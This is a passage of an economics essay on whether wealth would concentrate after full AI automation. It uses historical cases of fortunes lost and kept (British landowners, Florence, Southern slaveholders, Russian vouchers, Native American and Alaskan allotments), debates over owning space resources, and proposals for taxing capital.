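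In an exchange quoted in *Dos Capital*, Patel doubts that demand for human work in areas like sports and restaurants would hold back the rest of the economy, such as the construction of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects most of a star's energy. Owners who mainly want more machines can have machines build them. If owners receive nearly all income, save 90% of it and spend a fifth of the remaining 10% on human work, workers get about 2% of total income. Even a strong taste for human cooking might therefore have little effect on labour's share when most income is invested.

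The prices customers pay for handmade goods today are weak evidence of what they would pay for human work after transformative AI, because machines still can't match people at many things. Nobody knows how much more customers would pay for a human nurse if the machine were kinder and made fewer mistakes. Earnings from such work might also be very unequal, since millions of people can watch the same champion but a carer can look after only a few patients. Trammell suggests that new kinds of goods could also keep labour valuable by preserving some of the old bottlenecks, but thinks this is unlikely to permanently prevent growth from accelerating.

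### Who gets to live on capital

A high capital share would hurt workers less if they also owned capital. In a March 2026 draft, Bond and Kremens model an economy in which financial frictions sort people into capitalists and workers. The frictions are obstacles to borrowing or investing, such as a bank's demand for collateral or a fund's minimum stake.

A minimum investment can widen the gap between people who start with fairly similar wealth. Suppose a fund earns 20% a year but accepts no less than $100,000, while a savings account pays 2%. One woman puts $100,000 in the fund. Her neighbour has $50,000 and can't borrow the rest, so she uses the savings account. If both reinvest everything for ten years, the first woman will have about $619,000, which earns $124,000 a year, enough for her to give up her job. Her neighbour will have about $61,000, which earns $1,200 a year, so she will still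 depend on her wages.

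## What happened to old fortunes in past upheavals

At the start of the Industrial Revolution, British landowners held most of the country's capital and firmly controlled Parliament. Within about 150 years they had lost both. People who expect today's owners to lose their position often cite this as a precedent. But the decline was slow at first. The historian W. D. Rubinstein, who identified the richest Britons largely from probate records, concluded that until about 1880, roughly a century after the first cotton mills opened, more than half of them were landowners.

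Landowners then faced competition from cheap grain, which railways and steamships brought from the American prairies. Parliament had already repealed the Corn Laws, which might have kept it out. Wheat prices roughly halved between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Rents fell by less, but many estates carried large debts. An estate that collected £10,000 in rent and owed £5,000 in interest would lose half its income after interest if rents fell by a quarter. The government also introduced an estate duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8% that had risen to 40% by 1919.

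Taxes came too late to explain the early part of the landowners' decline, though they probably explain much of what happened after 1914. The effects of farm prices and new industry are harder to separate, because industrial inventions carried the foreign grain to Britain. New industrial fortunes also reduced the landowners' share of top wealth without making them any poorer.

Some landowners gained from industry because they owned what it needed. The Grosvenor family owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and is still among the richest in Britain. The Marquesses of Bute owned land above Welsh coal and built docks at Cardiff to ship it. Railway companies had to pay landowners along their routes.

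Many other landowning families couldn't easily move their money because they had used an arrangement called strict settlement to stop each heir from selling the estate. Until 1882, this often prevented them from swapping farmland for railway shares. The trusts that Trammell expects to hold fortunes together could cause the same problem if they tie heirs to particular assets.

Under full automation, price changes could still make one kind of asset less valuable, and governments could still tax estates. But the industrialists and financiers who overtook the landowners got rich partly through their own work and ideas, and newcomers might not be able to do that once machines supplied both.

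### Six centuries in Florence

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched surnames from a 1427 survey of Florence with the city's tax records for 2011. The Florentine government, short of money after wars with Milan, had surveyed the occupations and property of about 10,000 households. About 800 surnames appeared in both sources, shared by about 52,000 modern taxpayers. Barone and Mocetti estimated what people with each surname earned and owned in 1427, then tested whether those figures predicted the earnings and property of people with the same name today.

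People whose surnames were associated with higher earnings in 1427 still earn more today, but only slightly. The elasticity of earnings was about 0.04, which means that if people with one surname earned twice as much as people with another in 1427, their namesakes earn about 3% more now. People descended from a family at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn 5% more and own 12% more property than people descended from one at the 10th. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, because when Barone and Mocetti shuffled the surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced one as strong.

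Any remaining link is surprising because the elasticity between parents' and children's earnings in modern Florence is only about 0.46. If it had been 0.46 for twenty generations, the elasticity between earnings in 1427 and today would be 0.46²⁰, or about two ten-millionths. For it to be 0.04, each generation would have had to pass on about 85% of its advantage. Barone and Mocetti think that social mobility was low in pre-industrial Florence, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may also influence descendants directly.

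But 0.04 is far below what the persistence view predicts. If every fortune had grown at the same rate since 1427, the elasticity of wealth would be 1, and a family that was once a hundred times as rich as another would still be. Barone and Mocetti estimate that the elasticity of wealth is between 0.02 and 0.03. At 0.025, the richer family would now be only about 12% richer on average.

The true link could be stronger, since some people with the same surname are unrelated. It could also be weaker, because more than half of the surnames from 1427 are missing from the matched records. When Barone and Mocetti assumed that the missing families had passed on no advantage, the estimates fell to 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth.

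Property lasted better across generations than earnings, perhaps because parents can leave it directly to their children. Some families passed on occupations too. People who share a surname with lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths of 1427 are very slightly more likely to do the same work today. Parents could still leave property to their children under full automation, but a family tradition of practising law would be worth little if nobody hired human lawyers.

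### Families that lost their capital

Before the American Civil War, about half of all wealth in the South consisted of enslaved people, whom the law treated as property. Emancipation ended that wealth, and Southern slaveholders outside Washington got no compensation, although Britain had raised £20 million to compensate its slaveholders in 1833. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth at the 90th percentile of white Southern households fell by 75%.

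Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in enslaved people. Boustan said on the Research Highlights Podcast (*The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War*, 2021) that slaveholders lost about 20% more than similarly wealthy families, and that the largest slaveholders lost 50–70% more. Yet their sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

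Former slaveholding families caught up with other white Southerners after the Civil War, but the whole region fell behind. According to Ager, Boustan and Eriksson's 2019 draft, white Southerners were at least 50% poorer in 1870 than Northerners who had been equally rich before the war. Their sons still bore about a quarter of that loss in 1900. The draft also cites research that found much more turnover among the richest households in the South than in the North during the 1860s, so many planters dropped out of that group for a time.

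The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived. A planter's son who became a merchant counts as having a typical merchant's wealth, whatever he owned. The study is therefore better evidence that sons regained their families' social position than that they rebuilt their fathers' fortunes.

Ager and colleagues think marriage and family connections were probably the main reason for the recovery. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less than their own. Their in-laws could help with money or a job when the South's credit markets had collapsed. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families.

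Business skill seems less important, because slaveholders' sons also recovered in the cities, where they were catching up with families that included merchants and manufacturers, who presumably had plenty of business skill. But recovery wasn't inevitable. Other researchers found that in the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, slaveholders' sons lived shorter lives if their families had received less compensation.

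Family connections would lose some of their value under full automation, because they couldn't get someone like a ruined planter's son a job as a clerk. They might still get him a loan, or a stake in a private company that outsiders couldn't buy into.

The Chinese Communists went much further in trying to destroy the advantages of an old elite. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) studies landlords and rich peasants, about 6% of the rural population, and their descendants. Before the land reform of 1947–53, landlords owned about six times as much land as poor peasants. Afterwards the two groups owned about the same amount, and the average Gini coefficient for land within counties fell from 0.5 to about 0.1. From 1954, the state abolished private ownership of land. During the Cultural Revolution it closed almost all senior high schools and colleges for at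 least two years, and when they reopened, it discriminated against children of the old elite.

The old elite's children, who grew up during these years, had no more land than their neighbours and, if anything, less schooling. But by 2010 the grandchildren earned 16% more than other rural people and had over 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues estimate that the grandchildren had a 14.5% chance of being in the top tenth by income, compared with 10% if ancestry made no difference and 14.1% for the comparable group in the United States.

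These families had no land to leave, so their descendants can't have recovered by inheriting it. Alesina and colleagues found that the grandchildren did better on reading tests than other people with the same amount of schooling, worked longer hours, and were more likely to say that effort matters for success. The differences in attitudes and behaviour were much larger among those who lived with their parents, and absent among those whose parents had died early. The grandchildren also did better in counties with strong kinship clans, where their families had often been central to local life.

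China is therefore good evidence that families can pass on an advantage without capital, at least in an economy that pays people for reading well and working long hours, but poor evidence that capital persists by itself. It also gives a reason to expect the effects of confiscation to last longer after full automation, because a family that lost everything would have no wages to rebuild with.

### Families that won land in a lottery

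In 1832 Georgia gave away land by lottery that belonged to the Cherokee, who were later forced out on the Trail of Tears. Nearly every eligible white man took part. A winning ticket was worth about $700 on average, close to the median wealth of the time, and the winner could sell the land immediately. Since the winners were chosen by chance, they were no more skilled or better connected than the losers.

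*Up from Poverty* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) traced more than 14,000 of these men to the 1850 census, which recorded the land and enslaved people they owned. After eighteen years, winners were on average $700 richer than losers, which was roughly the original value of the prize. If they had earned 5% a year and reinvested everything, they would have been about $1,700 ahead.

The gains were also uneven. The poorest third of winners were just as poor as the poorest third of losers, and nearly all of the difference between the two groups was in the upper half of the wealth distribution. The poorest winners had collected their prizes at about the same rate as the others, so they must have lost the money later. Bleakley and Ferrie suggest that they spent it early, lacked the skill to run a farm, or took reckless risks, but the data don't show which.

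*Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2013) found that winners' sons had no more wealth, income or literacy than losers' sons, and that winners' grandchildren were no more likely to read or attend school. Winners had slightly more children, which would have divided the money further. A $700 prize split among five children is $140 each. The study followed the families for nearly fifty years, including the Civil War, so emancipation may also have wiped out some of the winners' gains.

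The lottery winners gained capital but no better connections, and their families' advantage disappeared, while the slaveholders kept their connections and their families recovered from the loss of capital. Both results suggest that money mattered less than whatever else these families passed on, but people in both cases could still earn a living by working.

Suppose two cousins each earn $60,000 a year for forty years, and one also inherits $100,000. Ignoring interest, the inheritance makes her lifetime resources only about 4% larger than her cousin's, and ordinary differences in pay or thrift can easily offset that. If machines took both their jobs, the inheritance would account for the whole difference in their resources. She could still waste the money, though, as some of the poorest lottery winners may have done.

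### Turnover among the richest Americans

Goldstein and Salib cite John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie as early owners whose position didn't last. Both men gained enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. The decline of these companies doesn't show that their early owners lost their fortunes. Carnegie sold his steel company in 1901, when J. P. Morgan was putting U.S. Steel together, so U.S. Steel's later decline cost him little. He gave most of his money away. When the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, Rockefeller kept his fraction of each of the new companies and became even richer as their shares rose.

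Lists of the richest people are more direct evidence. *Forbes* published its first list of the 400 richest Americans in 1982, and only about a tenth of the people on it were still there three decades later. Some had died, and others were still very rich but had fallen below the cut-off, which rose from about $75 million on the first list to $1.55 billion in 2014. A fortune that only just made the first list would have had to grow by almost 10% a year to make the 2014 list.

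American shares returned somewhat more than 10% a year over that period, if the owner reinvested every dividend. So an heir could have kept a place by holding a broad mix of shares and spending almost nothing. But spending 3% of the fortune each year would probably have been enough to lose it, even before taxes, gifts to charity or a division among several children. Spending, taxes, gifts and inheritance could all still break up individual fortunes after full automation.

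Many of the people who replaced them on the list had started companies. Jeff Bezos, for example, founded Amazon in 1994 with little money compared with the fortunes he later overtook. He could start with so little because he owned his own ideas and labour. If AI did the founders' work instead, careless heirs and taxes could still reduce the old fortunes, but far fewer people like Bezos would compete with them.

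## Whether a different starting allocation would last

Nearly all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies beyond the Earth. Nobody owns it yet, so governments can still choose how to divide the asteroids and the stars. How much that choice matters depends on what people do with their portions. If most of them sell, an equal division might have little effect on who owns what a generation later.

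### What a space miner may own

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. According to The Space Review, the majority view is that private companies can't own celestial bodies either.

Extracted material is a harder case because the treaty doesn't explicitly mention it. States disagree about whether anyone can gain property rights in it, according to Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (2021). A lot of money may depend on the answer. The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* cites an estimate that the ten most cost-effective asteroids would yield a profit of $1.5 trillion.

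Under the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, Americans may own, transport, use and sell material they recover from an asteroid or the Moon, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body, or ownership of one. A company could therefore own the platinum it mined but not the asteroid it came from. Defenders of the law compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the ocean. The comparison gets weaker as mining gets bigger, because a company that mines and sells an entire asteroid gets everything it could have got by owning it.

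A UN working group plans to finish its principles for space resource activities in 2027, and the General Assembly might then adopt them, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The principles won't be legally binding. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, written by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, lists the points on which members still disagreed in July 2025. One was a clause saying that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The United States and its partners already use that wording in the Artemis Accords, which are non-binding agreements about space exploration. Members also disagreed on whether to mention future rules for sharing the benefits with countries that do no mining.

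Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that members still had no common understanding on the extraction clause that October. In September 2026 the group published a consolidated draft. According to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026), the draft selects, combines or drops the earlier alternatives, but member states can still change it.

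Two less prominent points in the July 2025 version could matter a great deal if AI made space industry grow very fast. A proposed definition of space resources left out solar energy, the largest source of power in the solar system. Another disputed clause would let a country declare a temporary safety zone around a mine. If the zone kept everyone else out of a crater for fifty years, the miner would have the right to exclude others, which many philosophers regard as the core of ownership.

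### Who should get the stars

The "seizers keepers" outcome that MacAskill fears could begin inside our solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country with a brief technological lead could make it permanent by building solar collectors, without fighting anyone. MacAskill thinks politicians may realise that widespread space settlement is coming only a few years before it happens.

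The obvious alternative is to give everyone an equal share of the stars. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion, so eight billion people could have about twelve each. But MacAskill asks whether future generations, past generations and digital people should get shares too. If the population later grew to 80 billion and nobody had reserved any stars for newcomers, at least nine in ten people would have to buy, inherit or ask for one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that if people couldn't easily trade, many stars would go to owners who had no use for them, wasted them or used them to do harm.

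People could instead own some or all of these resources in common and decide together how to use them, though they would first have to agree on who votes and by what rule. They might also leave many star systems alone as nature reserves. Some environmentalists would see that as the only good outcome, while people who think a planet full of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock would see it as wasting almost everything.

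Since nobody has good answers, MacAskill suggests putting off the decision. Countries could agree to limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that new space laws include a clause making any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. This might be easy to pass now, while hardly anyone expects to make such a claim. MacAskill also likes laws that expire unless legislators renew them, but concedes that people might spend huge amounts competing for influence over each renewal.

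Goldstein and Salib prefer medium-sized private holdings, even if they are allocated on a first-come basis. They argue against dividing property too finely, citing the legal scholar Michael Heller, who in 1998 described Moscow shops that stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Hardly anyone could rent a shop because so many bodies had the right to block its use. If a project needs the consent of 100 owners and each agrees with a probability of 99%, it goes ahead only 37% of the time. Goldstein and Salib also object to common ownership, but they grant that there are exceptions, since the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities sometimes manage shared resources well.

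Arriving first doesn't by itself produce medium-sized holdings, though. Nineteenth-century American homesteaders got farms of 160 acres because Congress set that limit, and the owner of a probe that can copy itself has no reason to stop at one star. Free claims also encourage a wasteful race. If a claim is worth 100 and five companies each spend 20 competing for it, together they spend all that it is worth. Goldstein and Salib's arrangement therefore needs governments to limit the size of claims before anyone makes them, which MacAskill also wants governments to discuss.

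### Whether taking something can make it yours

John Locke gave the best-known argument for letting people take things without everyone else's consent. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he reasoned that people own their labour, so they come to own the acorns they gather or the fields they plough by mixing their labour with them. He added that people would have starved if they had needed everyone's consent to eat. But he held that labour gives ownership only "where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". A man who drinks from a river, for example, harms nobody, because the whole river is left for the next person.

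Robert Nozick was sceptical that mixing labour with something makes a person its owner. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. He also asked whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars would own that plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

Nozick noticed that a strict reading of Locke's condition would forbid taking anything scarce. Suppose a valley has nine fields and ten people each want one. Whoever takes the ninth field leaves nothing for the tenth person, so nobody may take the ninth. But then whoever takes the eighth leaves the next person without a field they are allowed to take, and the same reasoning applies back to the first field.

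Nozick therefore read the condition more loosely. On his reading, you may take something if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. Losing the chance to own it doesn't count as being worse off, and an owner can compensate people for other losses. The condition still stops the owner of the only waterhole in a desert from charging whatever he likes. But Nozick thought a free market would hardly ever break it, since private ownership makes an economy so much more productive.

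By that standard, the first people to reach distant stars could keep an enormous number of them. Someone who would never have left the Earth loses nothing, and a small fraction of the owners' gains might be enough to compensate someone who would have arrived a century later for what she lost.

G. A. Cohen thought Nozick's condition was far too easy to meet. In an example from *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), with numbers added here, two people farm open land, and one gets 10 a year and the other 8. The first then takes all the land, hires the second for 9 and keeps 15. Nobody is worse off, so the condition allows it. But the second farmer might have done just as well by taking the land first, or the two could have run it together and split the 24. Nozick compares the result only with leaving the land open, not with other ways of owning it.

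Cohen also challenged the assumption that the world began unowned. He suggested that everyone might have owned it jointly, so that nobody could take any of it without the others' agreement. He imagined two people, Able, who can work, and Infirm, who can't. If the land is unowned, Able can take it all and owe Infirm nothing, because Infirm could never have farmed it. If they own it jointly, Able needs Infirm's permission to grow anything. Both will starve without a deal, so Infirm can bargain for a good share of the crop.

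Most people might be in Infirm's position after full automation, so it matters a lot which starting point is right. The obvious objection to joint ownership is Locke's point that people would starve if they needed everyone's consent, since eight billion people with a veto each would never agree on anything. Able also isn't very free if she can't plant a seed without permission. Cohen accepted this, but replied that a worker who owns nothing, and must find an owner willing to hire him in order to live, is hardly any freer.

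Space law leaves open whether resources in space are jointly owned. The Outer Space Treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", a phrase governments have interpreted differently. The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closer to joint ownership by making the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2020 President Trump signed an executive order rejecting the idea that space is a global commons.

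### Wilt Chamberlain and the equal start

Nozick thought equal shares wouldn't stay equal for long, even if everyone agreed on them. He asks readers to imagine a distribution they think is fair, such as an equal one. Over a season, a million people each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. They all pay willingly, with money that is fairly theirs, so it is hard to see who has been wronged. To keep everyone equal, the government would have to keep stopping people from making such payments or taking the money back.

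Cohen replied that a fan might have good reason to object, because a large enough fortune gives its owner power over other people, including children who weren't born when the fans bought their tickets. Fans who thought about this might prefer a rule that let them watch the game but taxed away most of the extra money.

One season of payments to Chamberlain makes wealth only slightly less equal overall. If he and the fans each started with $10,000, he would have 26 times as much as any fan afterwards, but only about 0.003% of the total. A lasting gap requires many such payments to someone who saves them.

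Full automation would also change where the fans' money goes. Suppose robots play the games and everyone owns an equal share of the company that runs them. Each fan's 25 cents goes to the company, which pays to run the robots and returns the rest to everyone as an equal dividend. Watching the games then makes nobody rich, as long as people keep their shares. Selling the shares could undermine equality, and governments have tried both allowing and forbidding such sales.

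### Russia's vouchers, 1992–94

In October 1992 Russia began giving every citizen, including children, a voucher for shares in state companies. It issued about 148 million of them, each with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could swap a voucher for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash straight away. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that one voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars.

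For much of the programme a voucher sold for less than $10, and even near the end it sold for only about $20. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who worked on the programme, calculated that these prices valued all of Russian industry, including oil and gas, at less than about $12 billion, roughly the value of one large American food company. Buyers had reason to pay so little, since nobody knew whether managers would ever pay dividends or whether courts would protect small shareholders. Many families had reason to sell anyway, because consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, wiping out most people's savings, and they needed cash more than a claim on a factory.

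A ban on selling vouchers would have prevented some of these losses, but it wouldn't have made ownership equal. Most companies chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51% of the shares cheaply before anyone else could bid. By 1994 insiders held roughly two-thirds of the shares in the average privatised company, so a worker at an oil company could do far better than a teacher.

A ban also wouldn't have protected people from fraud. Tens of millions of Russians handed their vouchers to investment funds, many of which collapsed or disappeared with the assets. Some of the most famous fortunes came from a later scheme. In 1995 the government borrowed from banks, using its remaining shares in big companies as security. Banks that helped run the auctions for these loans also won them, and they kept the shares when the government didn't repay. A 45% stake in the oil company Yukos went for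 $159 million, and 38% of Norilsk Nickel for $170 million. A ban on citizens selling their shares wouldn't have prevented this, because the state had never given these shares to citizens.

### The allotment of Native American land after 1887

The United States had tried something similar with land a century earlier. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations that tribes held in common into individual plots. A head of family typically got 160 acres, and a single adult got 80. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it and local governments couldn't tax it.

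Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment, the policy of dividing tribal land into individual plots. About 60 million of the 90 million acres lost never belonged to an individual. The government classed land left over after allotment as surplus, and took it or opened it to settlers, often for very little money and sometimes without the tribe's consent. So about two-thirds of the loss came from how the government made the initial allocation, and only the remaining third could be evidence that equal shares don't survive a free market.

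The other 27 million acres or so made up about two-thirds of the land that individuals received. Some owners sold because they wanted the money, or because 160 dry acres were too few to live on. Many others had little choice. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early for anyone they considered competent, and between 1917 and 1920 they did this to thousands of people who hadn't asked for it. The land then became taxable, and an owner with little cash income could lose the whole farm over a small tax bill. Speculators got others to sign deeds or mortgages they couldn't read. There seems to be no reliable count of how many of the 27 million acres changed hands in each of these ways.

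The protection given to plots that stayed in trust had drawbacks. Owners couldn't easily sell or mortgage them, and at first couldn't leave them by will, so each death divided ownership of a plot among more heirs. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners that was worth $8,000 and brought in $1,080 a year. A third of the owners received less than five cents a year each, while the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering the tract.

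Protected land also produced less. In 1992 the economists Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck estimated that farm output per acre was 30–40% lower on plots in individual trust, and more than 80% lower on land in tribal trust, than on reservation land under ordinary ownership. Some of the difference may be because buyers had already taken the best soil.

### Alaska's unsellable shares

Congress chose a different design for Alaska in 1971. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act gave Alaska Natives 44 million acres and $962.5 million, or about 550 acres and $12,000 for each of the roughly 80,000 people who enrolled. In return, it ended their claims to the rest of the state, at about $3 an acre. That was the largest transfer of land and, as in 1887, it happened before anyone had a share to sell.

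The land and money went to twelve regional corporations and about 200 village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation, for people living outside Alaska, later received money but no land. A typical member got 100 shares in a regional corporation and 100 in a village corporation. Members could leave their shares to heirs but couldn't sell them for twenty years. Congress also barred them from borrowing against the shares or signing away future dividends, either of which would have amounted to a sale.

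Near the end of the twenty years, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress therefore amended the law so that the limits would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift them, and none of the twelve corporations has done so. More than fifty years after the settlement, Alaska Natives and their heirs still own these corporations, which still hold most of the land.

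The economist Steve Colt found that Alaska's twelve regional corporations lost about 80% of their original cash endowment in their own business operations between 1973 and 1993. In an ordinary company, disappointed shareholders can sell, and a falling share price may attract a buyer who replaces the managers. Shareholders in the regional corporations could only vote or complain. Several of the corporations have since become large and profitable, helped by natural resources and special access to federal contracts, but members who died in the 1980s benefited little.

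A sharing rule limited how unequal the regions became. Each regional corporation must divide 70% of its timber and mineral revenue among all twelve in proportion to their membership. If a corporation with a tenth of the members earns $100 million from a mine, it ends up with $37 million and the others get $63 million. A ban on sales couldn't have done this, because it would still have left one region with zinc and another with none.

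The original allocation also left out everyone born after 18 December 1971, the day the settlement became law, so some children got no shares of their own while their older siblings got the full number. The amended law lets shareholders vote to issue new shares to younger people, and several regional corporations have done so, which reduces each existing member's fraction. Anyone dividing up the stars would also have to choose between leaving out people born later and reducing the fraction held by existing owners.

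### What a ban on selling can protect

A ban on selling helps most when people would otherwise sell for much less than their holding is worth. Suppose a share will pay $500 a year for decades, and a frightened owner would sell it for $20. The ban protects her from a large loss. But if another owner is offered a fair $10,000 and needs the money for an operation, the ban could harm her health. Lawmakers can't easily tell these two owners apart. They could let owners sell only part of a holding, or only to other members, but having fewer buyers would usually lower the price.

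When limits on selling expire on a set date, speculators can wait for it, and owners who all sell at once get less. Alaska's solution was to keep the limits unless a majority voted to end them, so that one family's emergency couldn't start a wave of sales. But a member who wants to leave has to persuade thousands of others first.

A ban on selling does not protect owners from the government that enforces it. American officials lifted the restrictions on allotted land when they chose to, and Congress could do the same in Alaska. So owners with little political influence might lose a share they can't sell almost as easily as an ordinary one.

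Unsellable shares can also shrink as a fraction of the world's wealth if their owners spend the income while other people reinvest theirs. If other investors reinvest 90% of their income, a fund that earns 20% a year could keep up by also reinvesting 90%. But someone with a $100,000 stake would then get $2,000 in the first year instead of $20,000, which is very little to live on without a wage.

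## Whether governments could change who owns capital

Russia and Alaska each handed out property once. A government could also keep redistributing property through taxes, or own it on everyone's behalf. The British economist James Meade compared such policies in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) because he feared that automation would make the ownership of property decisive. He asked what people would do if an hour's work produced an enormous amount but nearly all of it went to a few owners. He thought this was a harder question than the one most people asked about an automated future, which was what everyone would do with so much leisure.

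He had seen something similar in Mauritius, a crowded island where a few rich families owned the big sugar estates. If a country has so many workers that one more adds nothing to output, the efficient wage is zero, because at any higher wage employers hire too few people. But at a wage of zero, property owners receive the entire national income. Automation could have the same effect in a rich country by reducing what an extra worker adds to output.

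Meade estimated that in Britain in 1959, the 5% of people with the highest incomes received 66% of all income from property but only 17% of all earnings. If wages made up 85% of total income, this group got 24% of the total. If automation cut wages to 75% of total income, it would get 29%. By the same calculation, it would get 66% if wages disappeared.

Trade unions could force wages up, but employers would then hire fewer people, and everyone else would compete for whatever jobs were left. A welfare state could let wages fall and top up people's incomes by taxing the rich. Meade thought this was better, but it would need very high tax rates, and the rich would still own nearly everything. Someone without property always depends on an employer or a public authority, because they can't turn down a bad job and live on savings for a while, as an owner can.

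Meade therefore wanted economists to study two other possibilities: a socialist state, in which the public would own much of the capital, and a "property-owning democracy", in which citizens would own it privately in fairly equal amounts, mostly through investment funds. To spread ownership, he suggested an annual tax on large fortunes and a tax on gifts and inheritances that rose with the total each person had received over their lifetime. Meade wanted millionaires to leave small sums to many people who had inherited little, and they could avoid most of the inheritance tax by doing so.

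Meade noticed, as Christiano did half a century later, that saving from wages helps small fortunes catch up with large ones. Automation, which he feared, would weaken that effect, and the taxes he proposed would have to make up for it.

### What taxes on capital would cost

Trammell and Patel think a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop wealth from becoming extremely unequal. In some ways, full automation would make redistribution easier. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to reward hard work, and many voters already think income from inherited capital is less fair than income from a job.

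The main drawback of redistributing returns on capital is slower growth. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and owners reinvest 80% of that, so the economy grows by 16% a year. If a tax takes a quarter of the returns and gives it to people who spend it all, and owners still reinvest 80% of what they have left, growth falls to 12%. After fifty years, the economy is 289 times its original size instead of about 1,670 times. The loss would be smaller if recipients saved some of the money. In today's economy, lower saving mostly makes a country somewhat poorer without slowing its growth permanently, because long-run growth comes from technology that makes workers more productive.

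A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, avoids this problem in a simple model of an automated economy. With a 25% tax, an owner who spends $100 gets $80 worth of goods and pays $20 in tax. If she invests the $100 until it doubles, she can buy $160 worth, so waiting doubles what she can buy, just as it would with no tax. If the government instead took 25% of her $100 gain, she would have only $175 to spend, so she would have less reason to wait.

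But a consumption tax doesn't stop ownership from concentrating. Someone who spends almost nothing pays almost no tax, and so keeps getting richer relative to people who spend more. The equal payments slow this by giving everyone something to save, but Trammell expects a few people to end up with the capital anyway. To prevent that, the tax system would have to take a larger fraction of large fortunes than of small ones.

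Whether this is a serious flaw depends on why inequality matters. According to *Dos Capital*, the economist Tom Holden thinks we should care about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth. Mowshowitz would happily let other people own galaxies if he became a thousand times richer and ageing ended, but he takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into political power. That worry is the main reason to redistribute capital itself, because if only income mattered, the state could own all the capital, let AI entrepreneurs compete to use it, and pay everyone an equal share of the returns.

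Taxing inheritances might discourage saving less than taxing the living. People tend to care less about their heirs' spending than their own, and Trammell cites research suggesting that about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they expected. The government could tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. But rich people might stop dying, which would leave no inheritances to tax. Mowshowitz expects this if medicine advances as far as everything else in the scenario. Wealth held in trusts could also avoid the tax, though Meade suggested, as one option, charging a high fixed rate when someone sets up a trust.

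A minimum spending rule would work even if nobody died. In the earlier example, patient owners who saved 90% of their income overtook others who saved 60%. If the law required everyone to spend at least 40%, the patient owners could save only 60% too, and if both groups earned equal returns, their shares would stop changing. If the government confiscated whatever part of the required amount people didn't spend, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above the 60% limit. It would be hard to enforce, because owners could count research or other investments as spending. Mowshowitz worries that owners would waste resources on a huge scale to comply.

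### When capital moves abroad

Investors can avoid a national tax on capital by investing in other countries. Suppose they have $100 billion of machinery in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax on capital. They leave the existing machines where they are, but reinvest all the returns from both countries in the one with the lower tax. Ignoring the taxes paid, the lower-tax country will have twice as much machinery as the other once the total reaches $300 billion. That takes about eight years at a 5% annual return, and about seven months at 100%.

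Capital can move even faster if machines wear out or become obsolete. Suppose machines lose 30% of their value each year and investors put all new ones, including replacements, in the lower-tax country. If total capital grows by 5%, after one year the higher-tax country has $70 billion of machinery and the lower-tax country has $140 billion.

Today, a factory also needs suitable workers nearby. Trammell points out that robot factories could go almost anywhere, including international waters and outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. A government can try to tax its residents on what they own abroad, but it may need foreign banks to report those holdings. The United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy through a 2010 law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers.

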